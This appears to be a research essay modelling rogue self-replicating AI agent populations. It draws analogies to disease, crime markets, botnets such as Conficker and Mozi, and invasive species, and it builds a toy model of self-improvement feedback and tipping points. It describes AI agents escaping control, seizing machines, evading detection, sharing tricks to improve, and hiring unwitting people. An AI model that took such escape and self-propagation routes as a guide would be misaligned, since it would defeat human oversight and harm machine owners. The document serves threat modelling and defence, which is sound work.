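where D is the length of an infection and L is the length of a life. With two weeks and 70 years, that is 0.05%. On islands with fewer than about half a million inhabitants, measles used to die out until a traveller brought it back.

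Lasting immunity would greatly reduce the number of rogue agents. In the earlier example with a million machines and an R0 of 3, the population settled at 667,000 agents. If every machine that lost its agent became permanently immune, and owners replaced their machines every four years, the population would peak at about 300,000 agents in a first wave and then settle at about 4,600. A patch that closes only one weakness doesn't provide such immunity.

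Malaria is closer to the SIS model. People who have survived many infections get less seriously ill, but they can still carry the parasite and pass it on through mosquitoes. Young children haven't built up this protection. Africa has 95% of the world's malaria deaths, and three quarters of those who die there are under five, according to Arab News' *WHO warns of increase in malaria cases and deaths*.

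Malaria is endemic, and it is also a catastrophe. The World Health Organization's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) estimates 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, slightly more than the year before. *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025* (Boechat, 2026) reports more than 26 million infections and 29,938 deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone in 2025.

Malaria's present level depends on a great deal of active suppression. Control tools such as treated nets and vaccines helped to prevent about 170 million cases and a million deaths in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). Adding these to the actual totals gives about 450 million cases and 1.6 million deaths, so by this estimate control prevented over a third of the cases and more than 60% of the deaths. These figures rest on modelling, because nobody can observe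 what would have happened without control. According to WHO's briefing on the report, urbanisation and better living conditions also contributed to the decline in malaria since 2000.

Malaria in Namibia shows what can happen when suppression weakens. Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that the country had recorded 122,612 cases by early September 2026, and that an outside review found its mosquito control had fallen behind. The previous spraying campaign, meant to hold down the addition rate, reached only about 40% of targeted households, against a recommended 85%. The same review judged absorption, meaning diagnosis and treatment, to be strong, which may help explain why only about one recorded case in a thousand was fatal.

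In Burkina Faso, by contrast, malaria cases fell by 32% and deaths by 44% between 2024 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The article comes from Malaria Consortium, which works on malaria control there and credits the combined control effort, but weather could also explain part of a one-year change. The longer record is more convincing. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports that 47 countries have now eliminated malaria to WHO's certification standard, so a level that looks natural in one country can be zero in another. In Namibia, 19% of infections were imported, and even a country that has eliminated malaria has to keep catching such cases. Similarly, a small but steady number of escapes could maintain a rogue AI population whose R0 is below one.

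The more malaria parasites there are, the more likely one is to develop a mutation that defeats a drug. WHO made drug resistance the main theme of its 2025 malaria report. But resistance usually takes years to spread, which gives researchers time to develop another drug.

### Crime as a market

Gary Becker, an economist, treated crime as a choice in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In his model, people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from using the same time in other ways. The expected value of the offence is

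EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the offender places on each outcome. For a burglar who cares only about his average gain, a burglary worth $1,000, with a punishment as bad as losing $10,000, pays only if the chance of conviction is below 10%.

Becker asked how much crime a society should accept. Catching more offenders costs money, and at some point it costs more than the crimes it prevents, so the best level of crime is above zero. On this view, the crime rate depends largely on how much people are willing to pay to reduce it.

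Isaac Ehrlich's *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* (1996) explains the level of crime by the behaviour of victims as well as criminals. As burglary becomes more common, households buy locks and alarms, so the average burglary yields less. Punishment reduces the return further, as a tax would. Crime settles at the level where the remaining return is just enough for criminals to commit that many offences.

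Suppose, for example, that a burglary yields $500 when burglaries are very rare, and 50 cents less for each burglary committed in the town per month. Suppose also that the town's burglars together commit two burglaries a month for every dollar of that yield left after subtracting the expected punishment, measured in dollars.

| Policy | Burglaries per month | Yield of each burglary |
|---|---|---|
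| No punishment | 500 | $250 |
| Expected punishment of $100 | 400 | $300 |
| Expected punishment of $100, and arrests of burglars who would commit 100 of the burglaries | 350 | $325 |
| Expected punishment of $300 | 200 | $400 |

In this town, burglary would level off even if nobody punished it, because the victims' precautions would make it less and less worthwhile. Arresting burglars who would have committed 100 burglaries prevents only 50, because households relax a little, each burglary yields more, and other burglars commit the other 50. Rogue agents replace each other in a similar way in the logistic model.

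Ehrlich's market, as described so far, has only one equilibrium. But crime can also make further crime safer. Suppose the police can make 20 arrests a week. If there are 100 offences a week, each carries a 20% risk of arrest, and if there are 400, the risk is 5%. If people are willing to commit 100 offences at a 20% risk and 400 at a 5% risk, the town can stay at either level with the same police force. A tipping point lies somewhere between the two, and a brief crime wave that passes it can leave the town with a lasting problem. Raaj Sah developed a model of this kind in *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (1991), in which people judge their risk of punishment by what happens to those around them. In the earlier example, the investigators' limited capacity created the same sort of threshold for rogue agents.

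In *Crime and Social Interactions* (1996), Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman tested whether offenders influence one another. They found that crime rates differed between American cities by much more than differences in local conditions could explain, as such influence would predict. The effect was largest for petty crimes and almost absent for murder. This doesn't prove that any city has two equilibria, but it makes them more plausible for theft than for murder.

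### What happens when the police stop working

In February 2017 police patrols stopped in Espírito Santo, a Brazilian state of about four million people, after relatives of officers blocked the barracks gates. The law barred the officers themselves from striking. The police union counted more than 120 killings in roughly the first week, about five times the weekly average for 2016, when the state recorded about 1,200 killings. Looters emptied shops, buses stopped running, and the federal government sent in soldiers.

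The union had an interest in a high count, but the rise is far too large for that to explain. The strike is weaker evidence of where crime would have settled, because soldiers arrived within days and many residents stayed indoors, the kind of precaution Ehrlich describes.

Denmark went without regular police for longer. The German occupiers arrested the police in September 1944, and only improvised guards replaced them until the following May. Johannes Andenaes, a Norwegian scholar of criminal law, reports that robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to about a hundred. Fraud and embezzlement rose much less, probably because the victim usually knows who did it. Wartime conditions make this case, too, an imperfect test of the effect of policing. Still, both cases suggest that policing keeps some crimes far below the level they would otherwise reach, and that these crimes can start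 to rise within days when policing stops.

A large gang can bribe officials, specialise and teach newcomers. But each recruit needs time to learn and expects a share of the income, and a larger gang has more members who might talk to the police. These drawbacks help keep ordinary crime from growing without limit, even where policing is weak.

### Spam and the payment bottleneck

Spam is the most encouraging of these examples, because most people barely notice it any more. In 2008, to measure how well it worked, researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and changed the links in its messages to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Nearly 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million messages. According to Buytaert's blog post about the study, *Spamalytics*, large spam networks could still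 bring in more than $3.5 million a year.

Filters account for much of that low success rate. Receiving mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the pharmacy emails, and fewer than one in 10,000 reached the inbox in the researchers' test accounts at Gmail. This is mainly absorption, because the filters protected readers without stopping Storm's computers from sending.

Storm also spread by email. Two of its campaigns sent fake greeting cards and April Fool messages to get people to run its program. The researchers replaced the program with a harmless one, and 541 computers ran it after about 124 million messages. That is about one for every 230,000 messages, which may be enough for a botnet that can send millions of them an hour.

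Sending more spam makes filtering easier, because every message gives the filters another example to learn from. A spammer who doubles his volume therefore can't count on doubling his sales for long. At the time of the study, one blacklist contained between four and six million internet addresses that had sent mail to accounts set up as traps. Kaspersky, a security company, estimated that spam made up more than 80% of email in the late 2000s and about 47% in 2024. That is still a large share, though the figures count all email sent, including spam that never reaches an inbox.

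Spammers also have to get paid. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected spam for three months and made more than 100 purchases to trace the business from the email to the delivery of the goods. They found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, counterfeit goods and software that spam advertised. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the three banks in Azerbaijan, St. Kitts and Nevis, and Latvia, and adds that spammers rarely switched banks because it was expensive.

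Three banks are much easier to police than thousands of hijacked computers. Virus Bulletin warned against expecting spam to end if the banks were closed, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Still, the study shows that a population can look dispersed and yet depend on a few suppliers. Rogue agents might also depend on a few suppliers, perhaps the companies that rent out servers, but agents that stole their computing power would not need them.

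### Conficker after six years

Old computer worms are the closest precedent for rogue AI populations because they too are software that copies itself. They can also show how long a population lasts after its creators lose interest.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. A third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. In early 2009, defenders cut off the worm's controllers by taking over the internet addresses it used. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses records of infected machines trying to contact those controllers to study the worm's growth and decline in 62 countries.

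In most countries, the number of Conficker infections followed a logistic curve to a peak around the end of 2010 and then fell by a nearly constant percentage each week. Asghari and colleagues think the peak came when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, because countries where it spread faster mostly peaked earlier. At the peak, between 0.01% and just over 1% of a country's broadband subscribers had an infected machine. After allowing for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows, differences in technological development and in the use of pirated software explained 78% of the variation between countries. People who use pirated software often turn off automatic updates.

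Infections declined slowly, by 37% a year in the median country, and nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. Asghari said in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the remaining users "might remain infected forever".

Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines, but Conficker infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. The providers may have ignored Conficker because it could no longer receive commands, so this isn't good evidence that such centres never work. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after a clean-up. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than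 the use of the old versions of Windows, so people with infected machines were apparently slower than average to replace them.

Conficker's decline of 37% a year, or about 0.13% a day, gives an estimate of the removal rate on machines that nobody looks after. The earlier estimate for rogue agents, based on how quickly companies detect intruders, was about 7% a day, more than 50 times as high. Conficker's true removal rate was somewhat higher than 0.13% a day, because the decline is net of any new infections. The worm also hardly slowed its host, whereas a language model would. But an agent that went equally unnoticed would need to add only about one successor every two years to replace itself.

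Conficker improved while its creators controlled it. In December 2008 they released a version that could also spread through USB devices and weak passwords, and it grew even faster. In March 2009, small mistakes by the defenders let the creators update part of the population again. The worm stopped improving once the defenders cut off that channel, but the infected machines kept running. The defenders' main achievement was therefore to freeze the population's capability, A, rather than to remove its members.

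### A worm with no one in charge

Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices, fits the idea of an endemic equilibrium better than Conficker does. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent it an update that removed the malware from infected devices. Most observers thought this was the end of Mozi. But Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored it for ten months in 2025 for *MoZombie* and still found about 12,500 infected devices a day, compared with the roughly 17,000 an earlier study had counted in 2022.

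The number of infected devices was steady, but the devices themselves kept changing. The average infection lasted 49 hours and the median about ten, which implies that Mozi had to infect roughly 6,000 devices a day to maintain its numbers. This probably overstates the turnover, since a device that restarts and catches Mozi again counts as a new infection, but the SIS model does describe repeated infection. Mozi could spread without anyone directing it, and Mohammed and colleagues found no new versions during the period. The newest weakness it exploited dated from 2022.

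Researchers had expected the number of infected devices to fall as owners patched or replaced them, and they suggest that people may keep connecting old, vulnerable ones. In September 2025 the number of infected devices on one Pakistani provider's network jumped from four to about 1,000, although the malware had not changed. In terms of the logistic model, the number of usable machines (K) increased and the malware population grew with it.

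Mozi is good evidence that software that copies itself can settle at a low level, about 12,500 devices out of the billions connected to the internet. It also shows that a purge may not remove a population for good, even when it starts with access to the population's own update system. We can't tell how much active suppression contributed, because internet providers block some of the traffic but many newer devices are also immune to Mozi's ageing methods. A population that kept learning new methods would have more devices to infect.

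### Why invasive species are easiest to remove early

Perrigo (2026), in the TIME article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, suggests another comparison, which is useful for the question of timing. An introduced plant or animal, such as the stoats that people brought to New Zealand, may have no predators or parasites in its new home, so competition for food and space may be all that limits it.

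Many species invasions start very slowly. Ingo Kowarik found in 1995 that introduced trees and shrubs in the German state of Brandenburg took an average of 147 years to start spreading. Sometimes this delay is only the early part of an exponential curve, when a doubling still adds very few plants. In other cases, an Allee effect holds the species back, meaning that it reproduces less successfully while it is rare, or the species can't spread until its surroundings change. For decades, an observer may be unable to tell a species that will stay rare from one that will spread widely.

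Removal is much easier during this period. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn studied attempts to eradicate weeds in California and reported in 2002 that professionals usually succeeded when the weed covered less than a hectare, but only about a quarter of the time when it covered 100 to 1,000 hectares. The cost rose steeply with area. Conservation X Labs, which develops conservation technology, also calls for early detection and rapid response, and thinks past responses have been too slow.

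Late removal can still work in a closed space. Conservationists have cleared rats from islands such as Bikar Atoll, where native birds and seedlings recovered within a year. Removal is harder over larger areas. Michigan Public (2025) reports that eliminating New Zealand's introduced predators would cost more than $100 million a year, and that some experts doubt it is possible. For some species, two survivors are enough to repopulate an entire area, according to the University of Auckland's *Protecting our ecosystems with smart surveillance technologies* (2024). Such species have practically no takeoff threshold, so removal has to be complete.

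When eradication fails, people may have to pay for control indefinitely. Sea lampreys, parasitic fish that nearly ruined the Great Lakes fishing industry by the 1950s, are now down by 90%, according to Discover's *Detective Dogs, Toads, and Artificial Intelligence Can Help Control Invasive Species*. Crews keep their numbers down mainly by treating streams with a poison that kills the larvae. When the pandemic interrupted treatment in 2020 and 2021, lamprey numbers rose again. The low numbers in 2019 had depended largely on treatment, though someone who saw only those numbers might have thought lampreys were a minor, self-limiting pest.

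Invaders can also improve as they spread, though slowly. Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that the cane toads at the front of Australia's invasion have longer legs than those behind them, because the fastest toads arrive first and breed with each other. The front advanced about 10 kilometres a year in the middle of the twentieth century and more than 50 by the time of the study.

### Where the comparisons break down

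A useful mutation in a parasite reaches only its descendants, and an experienced burglar needs months to train an apprentice. A new copy of an AI agent starts with the same skills as the original. It can also use what unrelated agents have learned if they record it where the copy can read it. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident shared what they had learned on their message board, and that OpenAI's agents used a public wiki for the same purpose in a separate incident.

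Exact copying also has a disadvantage for the agents. Measles vaccines from the 1960s still work because the parts of the virus they target have hardly changed. Ten thousand identical agents would likewise share any weakness, so a detection rule that caught one could catch them all. Defenders can distribute such a rule to millions of machines as exactly as agents can share a new trick, and almost as quickly, so the advantage goes to whichever side finds and spreads new methods faster.

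The comparison with crime fails mainly over deterrence. Prison takes years from a burglar's life, so f, the punishment term in Becker's equation, is large. An agent with a thousand copies pursuing the same goal loses very little when somebody shuts it down, perhaps only the resources needed to start another, so the threat of shutdown would do little to change its behaviour. Society would have to rely on precautions, such as better computer security, and on removing agents faster than they are added.

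Storm sent nearly the same message to millions of people, which made its spam easier for filters to catch. An AI agent can research each victim, write a different message and answer the reply. If that raised the success rate from one in 12.5 million to one in a million, each message would bring in 12.5 times as much money on average, and crimes that were unprofitable might become profitable.

Conficker and Mozi are reassuring examples largely because they stopped changing. Conficker declined as people replaced the machines it could infect, and Mozi still relies on weaknesses that are at least four years old. An agent that reads each new security warning, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, wouldn't have to decline as one generation of computers is replaced. Its supply of hosts would depend on how quickly owners apply patches, and a third of owners hadn't protected their machines from Conficker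 after two or three months.

The difference in speed matters most for early eradication. Conservationists who find a new weed can often spend a season deciding what to do about it, but people responding to rogue agents might have much less time. The Morris worm of 1988 infected some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, within a day (Azhar 2026, *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*). Rogue agents would probably spread more slowly, since they have much more to install. But if they doubled every two days, which is in the middle of Zhou and Freeman's range for home devices, one agent would become 10,000 in under four weeks.

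It is less clear how far agents could improve just by sharing what they learn. Azhar quotes the analyst Anusar Farooqui, who argues that societies of agents accumulate knowledge in an "unbounded process", so their collective capability could rise sharply even if the underlying models stayed the same. Azhar doubts that the process is unbounded, because AI systems have so far mostly searched and recombined existing ideas, though he adds that recombination can achieve a lot. Even a bounded gain could raise the level at which a population stabilises. If notes left by earlier agents doubled the number of machines that later ones could use, the stable level would double too, then stop rising once the notes added nothing new. Malaria parasites, burglars and cane toads have never had a comparable way to raise their own stable levels within days.

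## What happens to the stable level if agents can improve themselves?

In the logistic model, a rogue population has a stable level because b, m and K stay fixed. According to the argument for runaway growth, the population's own gains would keep raising b and K and lowering m. The argument has three premises:

- Resources buy capability. With more machines and money, agents can try more methods, train better models or pay for access to them.
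- Capability wins resources. Better agents take over more machines, or earn enough to rent them.
- Defences do not keep pace. If they did, agents could improve for years without gaining any edge.

Each premise has some support. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, agents set up devices more reliably once earlier agents had left notes, so a population can learn from its own experience. The year's rise in replication success suggests that better models would also take over more machines. The premise about defences is the least certain, because defenders can use the same models. Even if all three premises hold, the population could still level off, because each improvement also has to be large enough to make the next one possible.

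The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what return AI systems would get from investing their intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He considers both a single AI and a whole population of them, and the AI in his fastest scenario may expand by buying or stealing hardware.

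In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of improvement as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of making progress. He defined the "crossover" as the point after which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than people's work does.

### A model of the feedback

The toy model below is original and nobody has fitted it to data. Its purpose is to find out when a stable level exists:

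dA/dt = s + gA^L − δA

As before, A is the agents' capability relative to the defences they face. The term s is capability that arrives from outside, mainly through newer open-weight models that others have trained. The term gA^L is the capability the population gains through its own efforts. The last term is the relative capability that agents lose as defenders patch software and learn to detect them, where δ is the share lost per unit of time.

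The loop strength, L, combines two effects. Suppose that the number of agents adjusts quickly, so that the population is always near the stable level that its present capability allows, and that this level grows as a power of capability:

N = cA^x

Suppose also that the population's own efforts improve its capability at a rate that grows as a power of its size, hN^y. Substituting the first expression into the second gives hc^y A^(xy). So g is hc^y, and

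L = xy

For example, if doubling capability quadruples the population, x is 2. If doubling the population makes improvement about 41% faster, y is 0.5, and L is 1. Capability has no natural unit, so the exact value of L depends on how we measure capability. But the choice of measure doesn't affect whether L is above or below one, which matters more.

### Weak feedback leaves a stable level

If L is 0.5 and s, g and δ are all 1, capability stops changing when 1 + √A = A, which happens at about A = 2.62. Capability falls if A is 4, because the gains are 3 and the losses are 4, and rises if A is 1, because the gains are 2 and the losses are 1. If the agents couldn't improve themselves, their capability would settle at 1. Self-improvement therefore makes them 2.6 times as capable, which could mean a much larger population, but it doesn't cause runaway growth.

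At that level the agents' own efforts contribute 1.62 and outside progress contributes 1, so the population is past Bostrom's crossover, but it is still stable. Evidence that rogue agents were producing most of their own improvements would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that their growth had no limit.

When L is exactly 1, capability settles only if g is smaller than δ, and the stable level is s/(δ − g). With s and δ both at 1, that level is 2 when g is 0.5, 10 when g is 0.9, and 100 when g is 0.99. When g reaches 1, there is no stable level.

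Yudkowsky describes a physical process that behaves in much the same way. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi had calculated that after one more pull of twelve inches the number would keep climbing, and it did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. An observer who knew only the earlier readings would have expected the number to level off again. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium, and he points out that an AI with goals might work around an obstacle, whereas uranium doesn't push the rod back out.

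### Strong feedback can remove it

If L is 2, g is 0.1, and s and δ are 1, capability stops changing at two values, 1.13 and 8.87. The lower value is stable and the higher one is a tipping point. Between the two values, capability falls back towards 1.13, and above 8.87 it keeps growing. This tipping point is a level of capability, whereas the takeoff threshold that cooperation can create is a number of agents.

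A population at the stable level could pass the tipping point suddenly, for instance if a developer's best model leaked and made the agents nine times as capable. Outside progress could also raise s until the stable level no longer existed. The table shows how this happens if L, g and δ stay the same.

| Outside progress (s) | Level without feedback | Stable level | Tipping point | Time to recover half of a small setback |
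|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.13 | 8.87 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.84 | 8.16 | 1.1 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.76 | 7.24 | 1.5 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | none |
| above 2.5 | equal to s | none | none | none |

When s reaches 2.5, the stable level and the tipping point merge at a capability of 5, and above 2.5 neither exists. This is hard to predict from the number of agents alone. Suppose x is 2 and y is 1. As s rises from 1 to 2, the population grows sixfold, but it would have grown fourfold without any feedback. Someone tracking only the population could reasonably attribute all of the growth to better open models.

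Growth can look harmless for a long time after the stable level has disappeared. If s rises from 2.4 to 2.6 and stays there, capability takes about 16 units of time to climb from 4 to 6, 6 more units to reach 10, and then less than 2 to reach 100. If the unit is a month and x is 2, the population little more than doubles in the first 16 months but later grows a hundredfold in less than two months. Returning s to 2.4 would stop the growth only if capability were still below 6.

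Recovery time, shown in the last column of the table, may be a better warning sign than size. After a disturbance, capability returns to the stable level more slowly when that level is closer to the tipping point. If defenders closed one important weakness, agents would take almost four times as long to regain half of their lost capability at an s of 2.4 as at an s of 1. Measuring this slowdown would require watching the same population through several setbacks, and slow recovery can have other causes, including better defences.

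Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general version of the condition for a runaway. In an equation of this kind, growth can be faster than exponential only if the rate of change stays above zero at every level from the starting point upwards, because growth stops at any level where the rate reaches zero. When s is 1, a population that starts below 8.87 fails this condition, however large L is at higher levels.

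Ord also shows that equations like this one exaggerate how quickly a runaway would finish. Under this equation, with s at 1, a population that starts at a capability of 10 would become infinitely capable in 2.7 units of time. But improvement comes in rounds, because agents have to find a better method and start using it before it can help them find the next. If each round took one unit of time, capability would be 13 after two rounds, about 116 after five and about 1,360 after six. It could become infinite in a finite time only if the length of the rounds shrank toward zero. Rogue agents can share a trick within minutes, but setting up another agent has taken between half an hour and several days in experiments, which limits how fast any feedback that depends on adding agents can run.

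The model's result also depends on how defenders respond. The model assumes that they remove a fixed share of the agents' edge per unit of time. If they worked harder as agents became more dangerous, so that the loss grew with the square of capability, L would have to exceed 2 rather than 1 for self-improvement to outpace the loss at high capability.

### Would better agents mean many more agents?

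No one has measured x, and it probably changes as a population grows. In the earlier example of a million machines with m at 0.10 a day, if better agents double b and so raise R0 from 1.2 to 2.4, the stable level rises from 167,000 to 583,000, which corresponds to an x of 1.8. If doubling b instead raises R0 from 3 to 6, the level rises only from 667,000 to 833,000, and x is about 0.3. The feedback from faster copying would therefore be strong in a population that barely sustains itself and weaken as the population takes over most of the machines.

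For an established population, x stays high only if better agents can use machines that were previously out of reach, which raises K. If agents needed half as much memory, the same hardware could run roughly twice as many copies, so x would be about 1. Learning to get past a defence that protects most servers could increase K much more, but agents can do this only once for each defence. When nearly every reachable machine has an agent on it, x falls towards zero. L then falls below one, and a new stable level appears at the physical limit.

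### What do estimates for AI laboratories imply?

The other exponent, y, is also unmeasured for rogue agents, but researchers have estimated something similar for AI laboratories. They ask whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating it by improving software, without more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this feedback could be strong enough to keep research accelerating even as new ideas become harder to find.

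The main quantity in this debate is the return to research, r. If total research effort so far doubles, r is the number of times that software efficiency doubles. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain why an r of 1 is the dividing line. They write software progress as

dA/dt = E^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, E is research labour, λ measures the benefit of adding researchers, and β measures how much harder each further improvement is to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds one when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is greater than one.

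For a rogue population, the research labour is the number of agents, which grows as A^x. Making this change gives

L = 1 − β + λx

If β is 1, this is again the product xy, with λ in place of y. L exceeds one when x is greater than 1/r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares central estimates, including Tadepalli's own, and the table applies this condition to them. The last column is an original calculation.

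| Estimate | Field | Return to research (r) | Range | x needed for L above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |

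The chess estimate and the two by Ho and Whitfill come from researchers at Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Most central estimates are above one, but nearly all the ranges include values below it. In Tadepalli's simulations, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of cases. He warns that this isn't a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose to represent the published evidence. Better knowledge of the speed of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty.

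These estimates are weak evidence about rogue agents. Chan and colleagues note that the data come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Tadepalli and Ord both describe models in which this can't happen, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

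An r above one also means something different in a laboratory, where the equation has no term for losses because software doesn't become less efficient when a rival improves. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at their average values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. A rogue population with the same exponents would have to pass its tipping point before its growth could accelerate like this.

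No such growth could continue forever. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, include the distance to the limits of software as a separate quantity, and Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below one. That distance matters in practice because a population that levelled off after becoming ten times as capable would be a different problem from one that became ten thousand times as capable.

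### Can AI systems do the research?

AI systems already do a lot of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. On a test of speeding up a small model's training code, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold gain in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a gain of about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

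The company also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its supervisor. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and recovered about 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. This seems affordable for a rogue population. If each agent kept $32 a week, as in the earlier example, about 560 agents could cover the $18,000 with one week's surplus.

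But humans chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic says that Claude still has large gaps in judgement about which goals to pursue. This weakness might be less of a problem for rogue agents than for a laboratory, because they can score the goal "get more copies running" without human judgement. Testing a method on well-defended machines could still be slow and risky, since failed attempts might alert defenders.

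Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Critics think such figures are poor evidence of a coming explosion. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who said AI companies were joining a "hype train". Anthropic says that counting lines of code exaggerates the gain in productivity. The results show that AI can speed up AI research, but they don't measure how much faster a population would improve if it doubled in size, which is needed to determine y.

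A rogue population would also lack the people that laboratories have. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another, and humans perform those that AI can't. Without humans, the model's research output would be zero as long as any task remained beyond AI. This assumption is too strict for simple improvements, such as leaving notes for a successor, but the lack of people would be a serious obstacle to designing a new frontier model. Rogue agents might get around it by hiring people who didn't know whom they were working for.

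Experiments need computing power as well as labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. If they can't do so easily, adding AI researchers without adding chips soon stops helping, and a software-only explosion would require research returns so high that human researchers could have caused one too. Rogue agents partly avoid this limit because their stock of machines can grow with their numbers. But training a large model requires many chips with fast connections between them, so a thousand captured TV boxes are a poor substitute for a data centre. Scattered agents could more easily improve their tools and instructions, or make small adjustments to an existing model.

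Improvements of that kind may run out quickly. Notes nearly doubled the rate at which Zhou and Freeman's agents succeeded in preparing devices, but even a 100% success rate would be little more than double the original, so this kind of improvement could not cause runaway growth by itself.

### Would rogue agents fall behind the laboratories?

Rogue agents would probably hold only a small share of the world's computing power. Laboratories and defenders would have far more, so they would likely improve faster. Yudkowsky describes a similar objection to rapid self-improvement, that any one AI would contribute only a tiny fraction of the whole world economy's progress. He attributes this objection roughly to the economist Robin Hanson.

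Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million after allowing for uncertainty. This assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's models. The 1% of Nvidia's leading chips in the earlier example had room for about 14,000 copies of Kimi K2.6. The low estimate of 2 million researchers is more than 140 times that number, although several agents can share a copy.

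In the toy model, a small share of computing power means a small g, and strong defenders mean a large δ. With L at 2 and the other values unchanged, reducing g from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the tipping point from 8.87 to about 99, and the stable level now disappears only when s exceeds 25. When L is 2, this critical value of s is δ²/(4g), so doubling δ quadruples it. The objection therefore doesn't depend on L being below one, because even a population with strong feedback could be too small and too closely pursued to benefit from it.

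Proponents of the runaway argument can reply that rogue agents don't have to make their own progress. Developers publish new open-weight models, and a rogue agent can switch to one of them. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. Rogue agents would then benefit from the laboratories' greater computing power after a short delay, and this benefit would be part of s. A stolen or leaked model would reach them even sooner.

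This reply is correct about absolute ability, but A measures ability relative to defences. Defenders can use the open models too, and many get access to the better closed ones first. If both sides used each new model as soon as they could, a constant delay would handicap rogue agents by the same amount each time, and releasing better models wouldn't raise A.

Outside progress gives agents an advantage when defenders are slower to use it, which seems plausible for ordinary organisations. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use, and that patching weaknesses, rather than finding them, had become the bottleneck in defence. Chan and colleagues think cyber defence might keep pace with attacks because AI can accelerate both, but they add that human procedures could slow defenders down. A new open model could therefore give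 rogue agents an advantage until owners install the patches. If L were above one, even a temporary advantage could be enough to carry the population past its tipping point.

Rogue agents also need to improve only at finding machines, staying on them and paying for what they can't steal, so they don't have to compete with laboratories across all of AI. Their share of the world's research on these problems could be larger than their share of its computing power, though security companies and criminals work on them too.

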